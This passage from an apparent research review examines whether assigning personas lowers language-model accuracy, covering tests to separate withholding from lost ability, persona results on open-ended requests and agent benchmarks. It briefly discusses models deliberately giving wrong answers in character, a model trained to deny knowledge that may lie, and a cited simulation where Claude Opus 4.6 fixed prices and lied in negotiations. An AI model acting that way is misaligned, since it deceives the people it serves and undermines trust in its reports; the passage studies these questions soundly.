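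| Equalize reasoning length | Gap remains | Gap shrinks if short working caused it | Gap usually remains | Tests that allow no written reasoning |
| Look for the right answer inside the model | Present | Absent or weak | Depends on where the fault occurs | Mallen and colleagues |

Li and colleagues found that models and people find different questions hard, so the pattern of errors can help explain why a persona lowers accuracy. A character that withholds answers should miss questions that would defeat a real person of that kind, including some that are trivial for the model. A loss of ability should mainly affect questions that the model only just manages. In the Rasch model, for example, a one-unit loss of ability barely changes a 98% chance of a right answer but cuts a 60% chance to 36%. If extra text tips close decisions, those errors would also fall on questions that are hard for the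 model, so this test is better at identifying withholding than at separating the other two causes.

Balog and Bakken have run part of this test. The errors of their simulated fifth-graders matched real pupils' errors less closely than random guesses did, so there is little sign that the models were withholding what a fifth-grader wouldn't know. But the simulated fifth-graders made too few errors for a firm conclusion.

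In the role-exit test, a researcher tells the model to drop the character after a wrong answer and try the question again. A right answer shows that the model still has the ability, but the model may have worked out the answer only after leaving the role. Its own explanation can't rule this out. If the model wrote $56 in character and later claims it had already worked out the correct answer, $48, it may have generated that claim on the spot.

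In a better version of the test, the model must give its second answer immediately, with no written steps. Researchers can compare the accuracy of these answers with that of equally quick answers in fresh conversations. If the answers after role-play are more accurate, the model probably did some of the reasoning while playing the character. The fresh conversations should contain the question twice, since repetition alone can raise accuracy.

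A reasoning model's chain of thought may provide more direct evidence. If it reaches $48 and the child then says $56, the model has withheld the correct answer. If it contains only a child's muddled working, the cause of the wrong answer is less clear, because the model may be writing the character's thoughts as well as words. Marks and colleagues consider it unclear whether models treat the chain of thought as part of the character.

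Offering the character a reward has limited use, because a struggling child who is promised a prize still can't do the sum, and a faithful portrayal would keep failing. It would be better to give the character a way to succeed, for instance by adding that the child has peeked at the answer sheet, without revealing the answer. A right answer would then have to come from the model. Gupta and colleagues did something similar when they changed "physically disabled person" to "physically disabled historian", and most of the gap with the able-bodied version disappeared. The character could use the model's knowledge of history once its description explained why it would have that knowledge. But the new word may have led the model to use knowledge that the original prompt hadn't, so the result doesn't prove withholding.

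Repeating the question can also help. Shanahan and colleagues suggest that when a model replies many times to the same prompt, invented answers will vary, while a falsehood the model has learned as fact will stay much the same. A deceptive character may be consistent within one conversation but reveal its deception across several. For example, a dishonest car dealer might lie about a car's age to a buyer who knows only its mileage, and about its mileage to a buyer who knows only its age. For a low-ability persona, varied answers suggest guessing. Repeated answers of $56 suggest a stable cause, which could be withholding the correct answer or making a consistent mistake.

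Marks and colleagues describe a case that would be difficult to resolve with most of these tests. A developer trains a model to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a character who knows about them and lies, or it might switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020 whenever the subject comes up. In the second case the character isn't lying, but the model still has the information. To distinguish the two, one could ask about the Olympics and an unrelated event from 2023 in the same message. The lying character should still answer the question about the 2023 event, while the character with outdated knowledge should get neither question right.

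The tests of expert personas that allowed no written reasoning removed differences in reasoning length, but they can't show whether a persona and a plain prompt would perform equally well if both wrote out reasoning of the same length. Mallen and colleagues used probes to find right answers inside models while a character gave wrong ones, but those models had learned the character through training, not from a prompt.

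### Open-ended requests

Ji, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution*, tested personas on the kind of work people ask chatbots to do. They took real requests in which a user had assigned a role, such as a cardiologist writing a clinical guideline, and made a second version of each without the role. They gave both versions the same requirements that a program could check, such as a word limit or a fixed closing phrase. Eight models then each continued the conversation with a simulated user for up to five exchanges.

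A judge model, Qwen3.5-397B, rated expert depth from 1 to 5 using a checklist written for each request. Expert depth includes setting sensible priorities and recognizing trade-offs and unusual cases. The last two columns show the percentage of replies that met every added requirement.

| Model | Depth, no persona | Depth, persona | All requirements met, no persona (%) | All requirements met, persona (%) |
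|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.56 | 3.55 | 76.9 | 52.4 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.84 | 3.76 | 80.3 | 53.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 2.93 | 3.91 | 80.3 | 53.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 3.24 | 4.20 | 84.5 | 55.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.45 | 3.83 | 78.4 | 58.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.26 | 3.25 | 74.9 | 58.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.28 | 3.80 | 89.4 | 60.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.99 | 2.04 | 89.0 | 58.9 |

Depth clearly rose in six models and stayed about the same in Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B. All eight became worse at following the added requirements, by 17 to 30 points.

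The gain in depth remained after the researchers accounted for longer replies, and judges from three other model families also found it in a sample of 200 pairs. Human ratings of 100 pairs agreed well with the main judge's. It is uncertain whether the answers became more correct, because the judges disagreed on whether correctness rose or fell.

One example shows why the gain is better evidence about the baseline than about the role. A model without a persona gave a generic data-analysis procedure when asked for a way to detect sepsis in patients with brain or spinal injuries. When asked to answer as a data scientist, it also warned that giving large amounts of fluid, a standard treatment for sepsis, can be dangerous after a brain injury. The data scientist role doesn't obviously call for this medical knowledge, which the model already had but didn't use when answering the plain request.

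The drop in how well the model follows requirements needs the same caution as any other lower score. It seems unlikely that the model is withholding an ability to fit the character, since nothing about being a cardiologist suggests an inability to end a reply with a set phrase. The persona may instead compete with the requirements for influence over the reply. Ji and colleagues report larger losses for requirements about the reply's content than for those about its outer format, which fits that explanation.

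The size of the loss is suspicious, however. With a persona, each of the eight models, from a 4-billion-parameter model to GPT-5.4, met every requirement in 52 to 60% of its replies, although their baselines ranged from 75 to 89%. Some requirements may have clashed with the role wording in a way that affected every model. The researchers discarded requirements that conflicted with the task, but the similar scores make the paired prompts worth checking by hand. In the neuron experiments on the Big Five traits, every personality setting improved instruction-following, so giving a model a character doesn't generally cause this loss.

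### Planning and long tasks

A small loss of accuracy can matter much more over many steps. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 100 steps right and can't correct mistakes, it completes the whole task 37% of the time. At 98% per step, it succeeds 13% of the time. A test with 200 questions would probably be too small to detect that one-point difference. But agents can often correct mistakes, as o1's weak student did, and an error in one step may then only slow the agent down.

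Long tasks also require a character to keep to a plan, which a single exam question doesn't test. In twenty questions, a model can appear to have an object in mind without having chosen one, and a character that claims to have a plan may likewise be making up a plausible next step each time. Shanahan and colleagues note that a hidden internal monologue could solve the problem in the game by recording the object. A reasoning model or an agent that keeps notes could record a plan in the same way. The character may also change, because the conversation adds to the original description and can override it. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5.3's simulated pupils broke their profiles more often when the model received the preceding conversation, so a low-ability character may become more capable during a long task.

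*AgentPersonaBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests personas on agents that use websites and desktop programs. Each agent receives a profile with hundreds of details and an everyday errand in which one or more of those details should affect its choices. For example, an agent with a vegan's profile has to order dinner, but the task doesn't mention veganism. Some errands come in questionnaire, chat, website and desktop versions. Gemini 3.8 Flash acted fully in character on 84.7% of tasks, the highest rate among the 20 model configurations, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 at 82.9% and GPT-6 Astra at 82.1%.

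To pass the website version, the vegan character has to submit an order containing only plant-based dishes. An agent that succeeds has therefore used the model's ability to operate a website while playing the character. But the scores measure faithfulness to the profile, so they don't show whether a persona made the agent less capable. In one coding task, a programmer character who avoids error handling has to read a temperature log that may contain malformed lines, so staying faithful to the character may produce worse software.

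The models passed all four forms of an errand only 37.9 to 64.3% of the time. Huang and colleagues interpret this as fragility when the medium changes. But an agent that passed each form 85% of the time, independently of the others, would pass all four 52% of the time, so a low pass rate on all four isn't enough to show that changing the medium causes failures.

The agent experiments by Cao and colleagues measured task success with and without a persona, but they lacked a control for the added text, and none of the five tasks isolates planning. Results from short questions are a poor substitute for a direct test of planning. Zhou and colleagues found that when they reworded their prompts, predictions based on the old wording were worse than predictions refitted to the new wording in all six pairs of models tested. Their questions concerned opinions and decisions, not accuracy, but moving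 from an exam question to a week-long project is a much larger change than rewording a prompt.

If the persona selection model is right, the default assistant is itself a character, so at least one character can use the model's abilities to pursue a goal over many steps, including by dishonest means. Marks and colleagues mention a simulation in which Claude Opus 4.6, told to run a business for maximum profit, fixed prices with other sellers and lied in negotiations. Other characters may be less capable, because post-training has developed the assistant far more than any character a user invents in a prompt.

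A character's apparent emotions might also affect performance on long tasks. Marks and colleagues cite a report by Google's Gemini team that Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon and seemed to reason and make decisions less well when it did. The panic may have harmed its play, or the model may have expressed panic because the game was already going badly.
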